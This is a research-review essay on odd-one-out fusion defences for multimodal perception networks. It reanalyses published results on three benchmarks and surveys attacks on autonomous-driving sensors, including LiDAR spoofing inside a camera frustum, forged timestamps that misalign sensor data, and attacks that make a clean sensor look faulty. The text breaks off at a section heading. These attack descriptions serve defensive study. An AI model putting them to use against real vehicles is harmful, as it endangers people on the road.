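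The oracle is a plain network that never receives the attacked modality, so its score shows what a defense would achieve if it detected the attack perfectly and excluded that modality completely. The table gives action accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens, average precision for cars at moderate difficulty on KITTI, and binary accuracy on CMU-MOSI. The baseline column gives the score of whichever of the two baselines did better under that attack.

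| Task | Attacked stream | Odd-one-out network, clean → attacked | Better baseline, attacked | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Video frames | 31.4 → 16.8 | 6.6 (ensembling) | 21.9 |
| | Optical flow | 31.4 → 22.1 | 14.3 (gating) | 23.8 |
| | Audio | 31.4 → 22.1 | 8.0 (ensembling) | 25.6 |
| KITTI | RGB image | 90.6 → 85.1 | 57.2 (gating) | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 90.6 → 87.8 | 46.5 (gating) | 93.2 |
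| | Stereo depth | 90.6 → 89.8 | 41.6 (gating) | 92.8 |
| CMU-MOSI | Audio | 82.0 → 73.2 | 69.3 (gating) | 78.6 |
| | Video | 82.0 → 69.9 | 64.2 (gating) | 73.4 |
| | Text | 82.0 → 66.1 | 59.4 (gating) | 69.8 |

In the table, the defence recovers most of the gap between undefended concatenation and the oracle. For cars on KITTI, it recovers 93% to 97% of the gap. On EPIC-Kitchens, it recovers 77% under an attack on the video frames, 93% on optical flow and 86% on audio. On binary CMU-MOSI, it recovers 75% to 88%.

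Yang and colleagues say their method performs within 20% of the oracle. This is true in percentage points, since the largest gap in their results is about 10 points. But as a share of the oracle's score, the gap reaches 23% for EPIC-Kitchens actions under an attack on the video frames and 25% for seven-step sentiment under an attack on text.

The oracle isn't a strict upper bound, although the paper calls it one. Under an attack on LiDAR depth, the defended network scored 85.8 for cyclists and the oracle scored 85.3. An attacked stream can still contain useful information, so a network that gives it some weight can benefit.

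### The headline gains are differences between two defences

The abstract of the 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues reports improvements of 7.8 to 25.2% for recognising actions (EPIC-Kitchens), 19.7 to 48.2% for detecting objects (KITTI) and 1.6 to 6.7% for judging sentiment (CMU-MOSI). These are percentage points over the better of the two robustly trained baselines. For example, the method scored 89.8 for cars under an attack on stereo depth, 48.2 points above the baseline's 41.6. Each range also mixes several measures. On EPIC-Kitchens, the 7.8-point gain is for whole actions and the 25.2-point gain is for verbs alone. The gains over undefended concatenation are much larger, at 17 to 48 points on EPIC-Kitchens, 60 to 86 on KITTI and 16 to 27 on CMU-MOSI.

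The lower figure for sentiment analysis, 1.6, does not appear in the results. The smallest gain under attack is 2.55 points, on the seven-step scale with audio attacked. The gain in clean binary accuracy on CMU-MOSI is printed as 1.94, but the two scores differ by 2.94. The paper gives action accuracy under an attack on optical flow as 22.1%, but the supplement by Yang and colleagues gives 22.1% in one table and 21.1% in another. If 21.1% is correct, the smallest gain on EPIC-Kitchens is 6.8 points. These discrepancies do not change the overall conclusion.

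The quality of the baselines matters more. On KITTI, latent ensembling scored 71.4 for cars on clean data, 22 points below plain concatenation. Under an attack on the RGB image it scored 3.95, below the 14.3 of a network with no defence. Adapting this method to the task had evidently gone wrong, so information gating is the only serious baseline on KITTI. A better-tuned version of either baseline might narrow the gains.

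The gains on KITTI are too large to be noise, but the apparent loss of clean performance may not be real. Clean precision was 91.3 for the defended network and 92.8 for the standard one. When Yang and colleagues repeated the clean evaluation on three splits of the validation data, the standard deviation for cars was 2.7 points for the defended network and 1.3 for the standard one.

They report no such figures for CMU-MOSI, where the gains are small enough for chance to matter. The dataset has about 2,160 segments. If a third of them were used for testing, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two networks would have a standard error of up to 2.4 points. The 6.7-point gain under the text attack would probably reappear if the experiment were repeated, but the 3.9-point gain under the audio attack might not.

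### Detection is easiest where the clean pair is strongest

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked modality, or answered "none" when the data was clean. With four possible answers, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column shows results for a second version that compared the outputs of single-modality networks (class scores or bounding boxes) instead of the embeddings.

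| Task | Sample | Reading embeddings | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Clean | 66.8 | 55.9 |
| | Video frames attacked | 73.4 | 54.7 |
| | Optical flow attacked | 88.6 | 41.3 |
| | Audio attacked | 84.7 | 52.8 |
| KITTI | Clean | 96.2 | 91.9 |
| | RGB image attacked | 93.5 | 86.8 |
| | LiDAR depth attacked | 98.2 | 94.4 |
| | Stereo depth attacked | 98.0 | 90.4 |
| CMU-MOSI | Clean | 94.8 | 80.3 |
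| | Audio attacked | 95.3 | 90.4 |
| | Video attacked | 91.2 | 87.3 |
| | Text attacked | 86.4 | 78.5 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy between modalities. On KITTI, a network can detect cars from any one modality almost as well as from all three, so a false depth map conflicts with two other inputs that contain nearly all the same information as a true one. The modalities in EPIC-Kitchens overlap less, and the network recognises 19.0% of actions from the best single modality but 30.2% from all three. For example, the sound of a tap doesn't reveal whether the cook is washing a plate or a carrot, so the network can't use it to detect that an attacker has altered the visual input to show a plate.

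They write that detection improves with the redundancy between the two clean modalities. This holds better across tasks than within one. On CMU-MOSI, they infer strong redundancy between audio and video because adding audio to video raises accuracy by less than a point. Audio and video are the clean pair when the attacker alters the text, yet text attacks were the hardest to detect.

The oracle's score is a better guide to the detection rate. On CMU-MOSI, the clean pair alone reaches 69.8%, 73.4% and 78.6% under attacks on text, video and audio, and detection rises in the same order, from 86.4% to 91.2% to 95.3%. On KITTI, the two orders also match for cars (RGB, stereo depth, LiDAR depth). On EPIC-Kitchens, they match except that optical flow and audio are swapped. Detection seems to depend on how much information the two clean modalities carry about the answer, whether or not they carry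 the same information. This pattern comes from nine numbers in one experiment, so it is weak evidence.

Missed detections account for most of the accuracy still lost on EPIC-Kitchens. If the defended network matched the oracle whenever it identified the attacked modality and was always wrong otherwise, its accuracy would be the detection rate times the oracle's accuracy. That gives 16.1%, 21.1% and 21.7% for attacks on video frames, optical flow and audio, close to the measured 16.8%, 22.1% and 22.1%. The estimate is rough, though. For the version of the defended network that compares class scores, it gives 9.8% under an attack on optical flow, while Yang and colleagues measured 16.7%.

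### A third of clean kitchen clips are misjudged, but accuracy holds

On clean EPIC-Kitchens clips, the odd-one-out network is right only 66.8% of the time. In roughly the other third of clips, it flags an unperturbed modality as perturbed. The defended network still recognises 31.4% of clean actions, slightly more than the 30.2% recognised with plain concatenation.

A false alarm lowers accuracy only slightly because the remaining inputs are clean. If the network wrongly flags the sound, most of the weight moves to an expert that uses the frames and the optical flow, which together recognise 25.6% of actions. A pessimistic estimate assumes that the network relies completely on a two-modality expert for every misjudged clip. These experts would average about 24% accuracy, and total accuracy would be about 0.67 × 30.2 + 0.33 × 23.8, or 28.1%. False alarms would therefore lower accuracy by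 only about two percentage points.

The weighted sum also limits the harm from a wrong answer. If the network assigns 40% to "sound" and 35% to "none", the answer counts as a mistake, but the expert that reads every input still gets 35% of the weight. On clean data all four experts produce sensible outputs, and mixing them works like an ensemble, which often beats its members. The clips on which the network picks "sound" may also be ones where the sound is uninformative anyway. Extra training could explain part of the remaining difference, since both baselines also ended slightly above plain concatenation, at 30.5% and 30.6%.

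The ablation with a random odd-one-out network supports this explanation. Its accuracy on clean EPIC-Kitchens data was 30.1%, so how the weights are distributed hardly affects clean accuracy.

These error rates would be a serious problem if a designer used the same network as an alarm. Even on KITTI, it misjudges 3.8% of clean samples. At ten frames per second, that would mean a false alarm about every three seconds if the errors were independent.

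### On CMU-MOSI, most of the gain does not need detection

Replacing the trained odd-one-out network with a random one reduced action accuracy under attack to zero on EPIC-Kitchens and left car detection on KITTI almost as vulnerable as with no defence. Yang and colleagues do not define "random". If the network picked one expert at random, it would pick correctly a quarter of the time, and accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens should be around 5% or 6%. The 0.0% accuracy suggests that the network instead spread its weight over several experts, so the attacked embedding always reached the output.

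The results on CMU-MOSI are different. The table splits the gain in binary accuracy into two steps, first from plain concatenation to the defence with random weights, then to the defence with trained weights.

| Attacked stream | Concatenation, no defence | Random odd-one-out network | Trained odd-one-out network | Share of gain without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 56.9 | 74.5 | 73.2 | All |
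| Video | 51.2 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 56% |
| Text | 39.5 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 88% |
| None (clean) | 79.8 | 75.4 | 82.0 | – |

The random network's small lead under an attack on audio is well within the likely error, so robust training of the fusion layers seems to account for the whole gain there. The random network lost less than a point between clean data and attacked audio, as we would expect if the fusion layers had learned to make little use of the sound. Making little use of it does little harm on this dataset, because text and video alone reach 78.6%.

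The bottom row shows that detection also helps on clean data. Robust training lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points with random weights but raised it by 2.2 with trained weights. A network that can't detect when an input is under attack has to rely less on every input, which lowers its accuracy when there is no attack. On CMU-MOSI, training the odd-one-out network adds 6.6 points on clean data compared with random weights, more than it adds under attacks on text or audio.

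The split is similar on the seven-step scale, where 74% of the gain for text and 63% of the gain for video is present before any detection. The audio score with random weights is illegible because the cell in the published supplement contains "33.52.10".

### Weaker attackers, and attackers with a particular goal

The supplement reports three more attacks on EPIC-Kitchens, two of which were mentioned earlier. In the transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a single-modality classifier. In the feature-level attack, the attacker changes the embedding directly, within a limit of 3. In the third, a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network output the verb and noun of a random clip. Each cell gives three action accuracies in percent, for attacks on video frames, optical flow and audio respectively.

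| Attack | Latent ensembling | Information gating | Odd-one-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 6.6 / 12.0 / 8.0 | 6.2 / 14.3 / 7.0 | 16.8 / 22.1 / 22.1 |
| Transfer | 21.1 / 22.7 / 23.9 | 22.7 / 25.2 / 26.3 | 24.5 / 25.6 / 27.1 |
| Feature-level | 3.1 / 5.1 / 3.1 | 6.7 / 14.2 / 7.6 | 20.8 / 22.7 / 23.5 |
| Targeted | 6.7 / 14.8 / 9.6 | 9.3 / 19.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 24.5 / 27.7 |

Against a transfer attack, the odd-one-out network leads the better baseline by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Training the fusion layer on attacked data works nearly as well as the odd-one-out design, which helps mainly when the attacker knows the fusion layer. Under the transfer attack, gating and the odd-one-out network both score above the oracle, so they must still be getting useful evidence from the perturbed stream.

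The feature-level attack on video frames did less damage than the pixel attack (20.8% against 16.8%). A small change to the pixels may move the embedding by more than 3, but Yang and colleagues don't report how far their pixel attacks moved it, so the two limits are hard to compare.

Latent ensembling has a clean accuracy of 30.5% in the main experiment and the transfer test, 23.9% in the feature-level test and 31.0% in the targeted test. A single network would have the same clean accuracy in every test, so separate networks appear to have been trained for the feature-level and targeted attacks. If so, only the transfer test shows how well the defence works against a kind of attack that was not used in training, and that attack is weak.

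The targeted test measures how often the network still recognises the true action, but not how often the attacker gets the intended wrong answer. This matters for a self-driving car because mistaking a truck for a van is much less dangerous than mistaking it for an empty road.

### The comparison with full adversarial training has a puzzle in it

The main alternative is to train the whole network, including the encoders, on attacked data. Yang and colleagues tried this only on CMU-MOSI. The table shows binary accuracy.

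| Method | Clean | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 61.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Odd-one-out network | 82.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

The paper concludes that its method loses 0.4 to 3.8 points of robustness but gains more than 20 points of clean accuracy. But the first row is strange, because the fully trained network is 9 to 13 points more accurate under attack than on clean data. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a properly executed worst-case attack can't raise accuracy.

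One possible cause is label leaking. The attacker uses the correct answer to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain a pattern that depends on the answer, and a network trained on attacked data can learn to use it. The attacked scores would then be too high, and the clean score would be low because clean data lacks the pattern. A mismatch in how the clean data was processed could also produce these scores. In either case, 61.2% is a poor guide to how much full adversarial training must lower the clean score.

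Later results suggest a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, whose measure of modality vulnerability came up earlier, trained a multimodal transformer on CMU-MOSEI, another set of opinion videos with text, picture and sound. Clean accuracy was 77.9% without a defence and between 78.7% and 79.3% with four fast forms of adversarial training. At the milder of two test strengths, PGD on all the modalities together reduced accuracy to 22.9% without a defence and to between 71.5% and 73.5% with adversarial training.

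The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Zhang and colleagues perturbed features rather than raw inputs, and trained with perturbations a twentieth as strong as those in the milder test, which may be why clean accuracy didn't drop. Adversarial training is not a sure solution either, since the same kinds of training left less than 2% accuracy under the stronger PGD attack on AVMNIST, a dataset of images and sounds of digits.

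Their scoring rule would have revealed the puzzle, because it counts a sample as robust only if the network is right both before and after the attack. Under that rule, the fully trained network on CMU-MOSI could score no higher than 61.2%, its accuracy before the attack, whatever its accuracy on attacked data.

### Did the network learn to compare, or to spot tampering?

Yang and colleagues attribute the results to the odd-one-out network's ability to recognise what the clean modalities have in common and detect the one that does not fit. Their training data allows a simpler explanation. The streams labelled odd in training were exactly the adversarially perturbed ones. PGD may push an embedding into a region that clean data never reaches, and a network could learn to recognise such regions in each modality separately. It could then identify the odd stream without comparing modalities.

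An attacker could feed a car's camera a genuine recording of an empty road while a truck is stopped ahead. A network that compares modalities could detect the conflict with the LiDAR and the microphone, but one that checks for traces of tampering would find none, because the recording contains no adversarial perturbation.

The published results fit both explanations. Detection is best on KITTI, the most redundant task, as expected if detection relies on comparing the inputs. But the perturbations on KITTI were also twice as large as those on the video frames of the other two tasks, and larger perturbations probably leave clearer traces.

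The link between detection and the oracle's score is just as ambiguous. A strong clean pair can contradict the attacked modality more reliably, which supports comparison as the explanation. But it also makes the attacked modality matter less to the answer, so the attacker has to distort that modality's embedding more to cause an error, and the larger distortion would also be easier to detect.

The version that compares outputs uses differences between class scores, which express disagreement about the answer. On EPIC-Kitchens, its detection rate under attack was 41% to 55%, well above chance but far below the 73% to 89% of the version that reads embeddings. Disagreement about the answer is therefore enough for some detection. Yang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings also contain useful context, such as the type of kitchen scene, but the embeddings could equally contain clearer traces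 of the PGD attack.

The text attacks provide the best evidence that the network detects attacks by comparing its inputs. These attacks swap one word for another, which leaves a sentence of ordinary words without the fine-grained noise that PGD adds to an image, and the network still detected 86.4% of them. However, an odd word choice could also reveal an attack without any comparison between inputs.

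In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) at least show that attacks can create disagreement between inputs as a side effect. They attacked networks that recognise events from picture and sound, using four methods of increasing strength. Stronger attacks produced lower cosine similarity between the picture and sound features, which a network that compares the two could measure. But they perturbed both inputs, and similarity also falls when an embedding no longer represents anything meaningful.

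A simple control that swaps in a clean stream from another sample would distinguish the two explanations. Training covered only two of the four combinations below.

| | Content agrees with the other streams | Content disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **No perturbation** | Ordinary clean sample, labelled "none" | Stream from another sample, never shown |
| **Perturbation** | Harmless perturbation, never shown | Adversarial attack, labelled "odd" |

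The top right cell pairs the LiDAR and microphone streams from the truck scene with a camera image of a different, empty road. If the trained network selects the camera about as often as it does under attack, it compares modalities, but if it mostly outputs "none", it depends on traces. The bottom left cell reverses the test, using a perturbation as large as PGD's that leaves the camera's own prediction unchanged. A network that compares content should output "none" there.

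The tester should swap streams only between clips with different labels, because two random kitchen clips may both show someone washing up. Clean sensors often disagree, so perfect detection isn't a reasonable standard. The test needs only the existing network and shuffled data, with no new training or PGD. Yang and colleagues did not report this test, and no later study appears to have run it.

A designer could also add swapped streams, labelled as odd, to the training data. This would stop the network from relying on perturbation traces alone. It would also bring the method closer to the shuffled video clips that inspired it, where the odd element never contained an adversarial perturbation.

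### No independent replication so far

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these results, on the original three tasks or on newer networks. The closest comparison is the 2025 work of Zhang, Liang and colleagues, who list the method as a baseline under the name "single-source defensive fusion". Their account of the defence experiment names the other four baselines but not this one, and gives no score for it. Their test would also have been unsuitable, because it used two modalities and attacked both, which leaves no clean majority to compare against.

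Most later methods are designed to make every modality harder to attack rather than to identify the attacked one. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that reduces how strongly the loss reacts to each modality. Under the stronger PGD attack on CMU-MOSEI, this raised robust accuracy from 56–64% to 66–69%. When they attacked one modality at a time, the penalty helped most for the modalities that had been most vulnerable. They did not compare their method with an odd-one-out network.

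Robust training has not removed the differences in vulnerability between modalities. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* tested three widely used methods on clips with picture and sound, and all three remained more vulnerable to attacks on the sound than on the picture. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes other directions, including adversarial training on several channels and cleaning each input before fusion. The measured evidence for odd-one-out fusion still comes from one group's 2021 experiments, which used encoders from that period and ten-step attacks.

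## Can an attacker who controls one input avoid being the odd one out?

A consistency check detects false content only when that content conflicts with the clean streams, and an attacker who controls one stream can often avoid that conflict. The attacker can choose false content that fits the other sensors' data, or change something that only the attacked sensor can detect. They can also try to make a clean stream look wrong, so that the fusion layer excludes it instead.

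### Fake LiDAR points where the camera already sees a car

An attacker can add points to a LiDAR scan by firing laser pulses back at the scanner. The scanner calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so the attacker sets the distance of a fake point by choosing the delay. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests how well this works against detectors that also use a camera. Its attacker can't touch the camera, knows nothing about the network and can add at most 200 points per scan.

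In the naive version of the attack, the fake points imitate a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead, regardless of what the camera image shows there. This often fools detectors that use only LiDAR, but three of the four fusion detectors tested generally reported a fake car in less than 5% of attempts. They resisted the attack because nothing in the camera image matched the fake points. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

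The frustum attack puts the points where something does match. A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. If a point is X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead, it appears in the image at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the camera's focal length. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves this position unchanged. A car 25 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left appears at 0.04f from the centre, and so does anything 32 metres ahead and 1.28 metres to the left. All the points that could lie behind the camera's box around a car form a pyramid-shaped region, the frustum. Fake points anywhere inside it agree with the image.

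In one example, Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 LiDAR points in a random pattern 7 metres behind a car that was 25 metres away. The detector reported a car at the fake position and none at the real one, even though the real car had 238 points. This detector looks for one object per frustum, so it could not report both.

They then simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion, with vehicles from KITTI. They tested each vehicle with many combinations of the number of fake points (2 to 200) and their position (from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it). For nearly 100% of vehicles 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a fake object, whichever detector was used. At 35 metres, a suitable combination hid half of the real vehicles from every detector except EPNET.

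These percentages show how often a successful attack exists, not how often a single attempt succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with the 5% for naive spoofing. A real attacker can't try every combination on the same scene. But the attack doesn't need much precision. The smallest number of fake points that worked averaged fewer than 20 for nearly all detectors, and random patterns did about as well as car-shaped ones. In a test with real hardware, a laser behind a parked car could move fake points back and forth within the frustum. But both the scanner and the laser were stationary, and aiming at a moving car is harder.

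The fake position can still conflict with other evidence. An object 32 metres away would have to be 2.3 metres wide to look as wide in the image as a 1.8-metre-wide car at 25 metres. That is too wide for most cars but normal for a truck. Radar or a stereo camera would also measure the distance independently. Yang and colleagues gave their odd-one-out network a stereo depth map on KITTI, so it might detect this attack, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not test such a network.

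An earlier defence called LIFE finds features in stereo images and then looks for LiDAR points that match them. Hallyburton and colleagues argue, without running LIFE, that it would miss the frustum attack because it never checks fake points where it has no image features. To catch those points with a stereo camera, a defence must also start from each LiDAR point and test whether the image supports it.

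### Information that only one sensor has

Comparing sensors can't reveal false data about something the other sensors can't measure. Suppose an attacker changes the camera's view of a speed limit sign from 30 to 80. The LiDAR scanner measures the sign's position and outline, which are the same for both limits. It also records how strongly surfaces reflect its pulses, which may reveal some markings at close range, but usually not enough to read the number. The microphone records nothing about the sign. Traffic lights have the same problem, because only the camera can tell red from green.

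Kim and Ghosh's division of a source into a private part and a shared part makes this precise. Let a₁ be what only the camera perceives, s what it shares with the other sensors, and x₂ the other sensors' data. If a₁ says nothing further about x₂ once s is known, the probability of seeing all three together is

p(a₁, s, x₂) = p(a₁ | s) · p(s, x₂).

Replacing the true a₁ with a false one changes only the first factor, which doesn't contain x₂. The false value can look suspicious if it is unusual in that setting, such as a speed limit of 80 on a narrow residential street. But if both limits are equally common on that kind of road, the combination is as probable as before, and even a perfect consistency check can't detect the change.

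The frustum attack is a milder case of the same problem. The camera limits the fake object's direction and, roughly, its size, but not its distance.

Detecting the tampering by other means doesn't restore the lost information. PGD might leave traces in the camera embedding that a network trained on attacked data can recognise, but a sticker with an ordinary "8" on it probably wouldn't. Even if the network excluded the camera, it still wouldn't know the speed limit. On EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy still falls by about eight points even when the network excludes the video frames perfectly. A sensor is worth adding for the private information it provides, but the network can't check that information against the other sensors. A digital map with speed limits would help because it would be a second modality with the same information.

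### Making a clean sensor look like the culprit

An attacker who can't hide a disagreement may be able to shift the blame for it. Consider the consistency score that averages a modality's similarity to the others. The attacker controls the camera and can influence its similarity to the LiDAR, a, and to the microphone, b. The similarity between the LiDAR and the microphone, r, is out of reach. The scores are

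camera: (a + b)/2, LiDAR: (a + r)/2, microphone: (b + r)/2.

The LiDAR gets the lowest score exactly when the false camera image matches the microphone better than it matches the LiDAR (b > a) and better than the LiDAR matches the microphone (b > r).

Suppose the truck's engine is hard to hear over the wind, so r is only 0.5. If the attacker achieves a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the scores are 0.45 for the camera, 0.35 for the LiDAR and 0.60 for the microphone. A fusion layer that drops the lowest scorer then discards the LiDAR, the only sensor that clearly detects the truck, and relies on a false image and an ambiguous sound. If the engine is loud and r is 0.9, b must exceed 0.9, which is hard to achieve with a false image of an empty road. The attacker can therefore get a clean sensor dropped most easily when the clean sensors already disagree, as they often do in ordinary driving.

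A similar trick works against CARLO, a published defence that inspects only LiDAR data. To reject fake objects, CARLO discards any detected object that many laser pulses seem to pass through, because a solid car would block them. Hallyburton and colleagues placed up to 200 random fake points behind real vehicles, which made the vehicles look transparent. At 50 metres, CARLO then discarded the real vehicle in more than 40% of cases. The attack removed single objects rather than a whole stream.

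An attacker can also create a disagreement without falsifying any sensor readings. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack, DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A car's sensors don't all record at the same instant, so its software pairs each camera image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest. It accepts the pair if the two timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, which was 0.1 seconds on their test network. An attacker with access to the car's internal network can put a new timestamp on an old scan, so that the pair passes this check and the fusion layer combines the old scan with a current image.

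The table shows how delays to one sensor affected three existing networks. MVXNet and BEVFusion detect objects, and their scores are mean average precision. MMF-JDT tracks cars across frames, and its score is a standard measure of tracking accuracy. Shahriar and colleagues measured all the scores on a scale where 100 is best.

| Network and task | No delay | Camera late by 1 frame | Camera late by 5 | LiDAR late by 1 frame | LiDAR late by 5 |
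|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 20.2 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking cars | 82.1 | 72.4 | 7.3 | 80.9 | 80.5 |

The detectors depend mostly on LiDAR and the tracker mostly on the camera, so the attacker has to know which stream to delay. Many of the detections MVXNet lost when its score fell from 84.1 to 9.7 may be cars that it still detected but placed slightly wrong. KITTI records ten frames per second, so at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a scan that is one frame old puts a car 1 metre from its current position. For a car 4 metres long, the predicted and true boxes then overlap by only 60%, and KITTI's usual rule requires 70%. BEVFusion's scores are puzzling because they barely change between a delay of one frame and a delay of five, although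 moving objects get further from their old positions with each frame.

The consequences can still be serious. In a simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system, the attacker sent old LiDAR scans with new timestamps just before the genuine ones arrived. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues haven't tried the attack on a real car.

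None of these networks excludes a sensor, so the results don't show that a timing attack can get a clean stream discarded, but the way the software pairs data suggests how it might. If the attacker labels current LiDAR scans as half a second old, the software pairs them with camera images from half a second ago, provided these are still in its buffer. The camera data is then out of date, even though the attacker never touched it, and a check against radar or the car's own movement would identify the camera as the faulty sensor.

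The same group tested a consistency defence against delays to a single stream. In *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to give camera and LiDAR data from the same moment similar embeddings. Their detector, AION, compares three recent camera embeddings with three recent LiDAR embeddings, producing a 3 × 3 grid of similarities. If the sensors are synchronised, the highest values lie on the diagonal. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity, and a low total indicates misalignment.

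AION's average AUROC was 0.949 for camera delays and 0.950 for LiDAR delays. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sequence gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. The test covered seven patterns of delay, such as frozen frames, random jitter and slow drift. Shahriar and colleagues fixed these patterns in advance and didn't search for delays that AION would miss. AION also measures only whether the streams are out of sync and doesn't choose which one to exclude.

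### What a fair test of the detector requires

Detectors of adversarial inputs have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and broke them all by choosing a suitable loss function for each. Testing with adaptive attacks became standard practice, but defences tested this way still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that an attack has to be designed by hand for each defence.

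For an odd-one-out network, the attacker has two aims: to cause a wrong answer and to control which modality gets the blame. A joint attack on modality i searches for the perturbation δ within the size limit that maximises

L( f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y ) + λ log o(z)ₜ

The first term is the task loss, as before. In the second, o(z)ₜ is the probability that the odd-one-out network assigns to answer t, computed from the attacked embeddings. If t is "none", the attacker is trying to go unnoticed, and if t is a clean modality, the attacker is trying to make the network pick that modality as the odd one out. λ weights the second term.

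A search guided by the task loss alone can get stuck, even though that loss should in principle be enough because an undetected attack does more damage. Once the network gives 99.9% of the weight to the expert that ignores the camera, changing the camera image affects only the remaining 0.1% of the output. The loss is then almost flat, and its gradient may give little information about how to make the network use the camera again. The second term still responds to small changes in the odd-one-out network's output, so it gives the search a direction.

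A thorough tester would try several values of λ and every possible t, start from several random points, and increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. A sample should count as robust only if the network withstands every attack on it. If four attacks each defeat 10 out of 100 samples, with no overlap, any one attack alone would suggest 90% robustness, but the true figure is at most 60%.

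Yang and colleagues rightly computed their attacks through the complete defended network; many evaluations are weak because the attack ignores the defence. But they used only ten steps of PGD, which is a short search, and optimised only the task loss. The network may have learned to resist the attacks that ten steps can find and still be vulnerable to a longer search.

Their accuracies under attack are therefore upper limits on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack of the same size. The joint attack would matter most on KITTI, where nearly all of the protection depended on a high detection rate. On EPIC-Kitchens, about a quarter of the attacks on video frames already escaped correct identification, even though the loss had no term that rewarded this. A longer search would still miss fake LiDAR points and old scans with new timestamps, which a limit on how much each pixel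 may change doesn't cover, so these need separate tests.

### Checks over time, abstaining and weight limits

One reply is that a false object has to behave plausibly from one moment to the next. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts where an object will be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Their tracker ignored measurements that were too far from the prediction, as measured by

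g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

where z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and Q describes how large such differences normally are. In one dimension, a gate that keeps 99% of genuine measurements accepts anything within about 2.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the attacker can be off by up to 1.3 metres each time, and the next prediction moves towards the false position.

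A gradual attack passed this check. In one scene, the attacker made ten false detections over two seconds, each closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another, five false positions within one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which would cause the attacked car's cruise control to speed up towards it. These are two simulated cases, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Checks over time still make an attack harder, since a single false detection would probably have no effect, but they don't stop an attacker who can sustain false detections for a second or two.

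Timing attacks have a more direct remedy, because the car can verify a timestamp without interpreting the image. Shahriar and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, clocks built into the hardware and sequence numbers that can only increase. A signature doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the device that signs the data.

A network could also abstain when it can't identify which sensor is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a car with low confidence in its sensors should slow down, keep a greater distance or hand over some control. This would help in the example with the quiet engine, where the scores of 0.35 and 0.45 are too close to identify the LiDAR as the faulty sensor. It wouldn't help with the altered speed limit sign, because no inputs disagree and so nothing lowers the network's confidence. Abstaining also makes it easy for an attacker to stop the car by causing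 an obvious disagreement.

Limiting each modality's weight works even if the attack goes undetected, but only if the outputs are limited too. Equal weights did not protect mean fusion, because its logits have no upper limit. If each modality outputs a probability instead, an attacker with a third of the weight can shift the result by at most a third. For example, if the weights are equal and an attacked camera gives "truck" a probability of 0, the fused probability still exceeds 0.5 as long as the LiDAR and the microphone average more than 0.75.

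With only three modalities, any such limit below one half prevents the network from fully excluding the odd one out, even when it has correctly identified that sensor as false. The weights must add up to 1, so if one modality gets no weight, at least one of the other two must get half or more. The limit also does harm when there is no attack, because the camera would get less than half the weight on a speed-limit sign that no other sensor can read.

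## What happens when two streams are perturbed together?

The odd-one-out network, the median and the consistency scores can all withstand one corrupted stream because the clean streams still outnumber it. Yang and colleagues assumed that separate sensors rarely fail together. A car's sensors have separate electronics but observe the same road, so one object on it can mislead several of them. Once an attacker controls two of three streams, the outcome depends largely on whether the false content in those two streams matches.

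### Coordinated and uncoordinated perturbations

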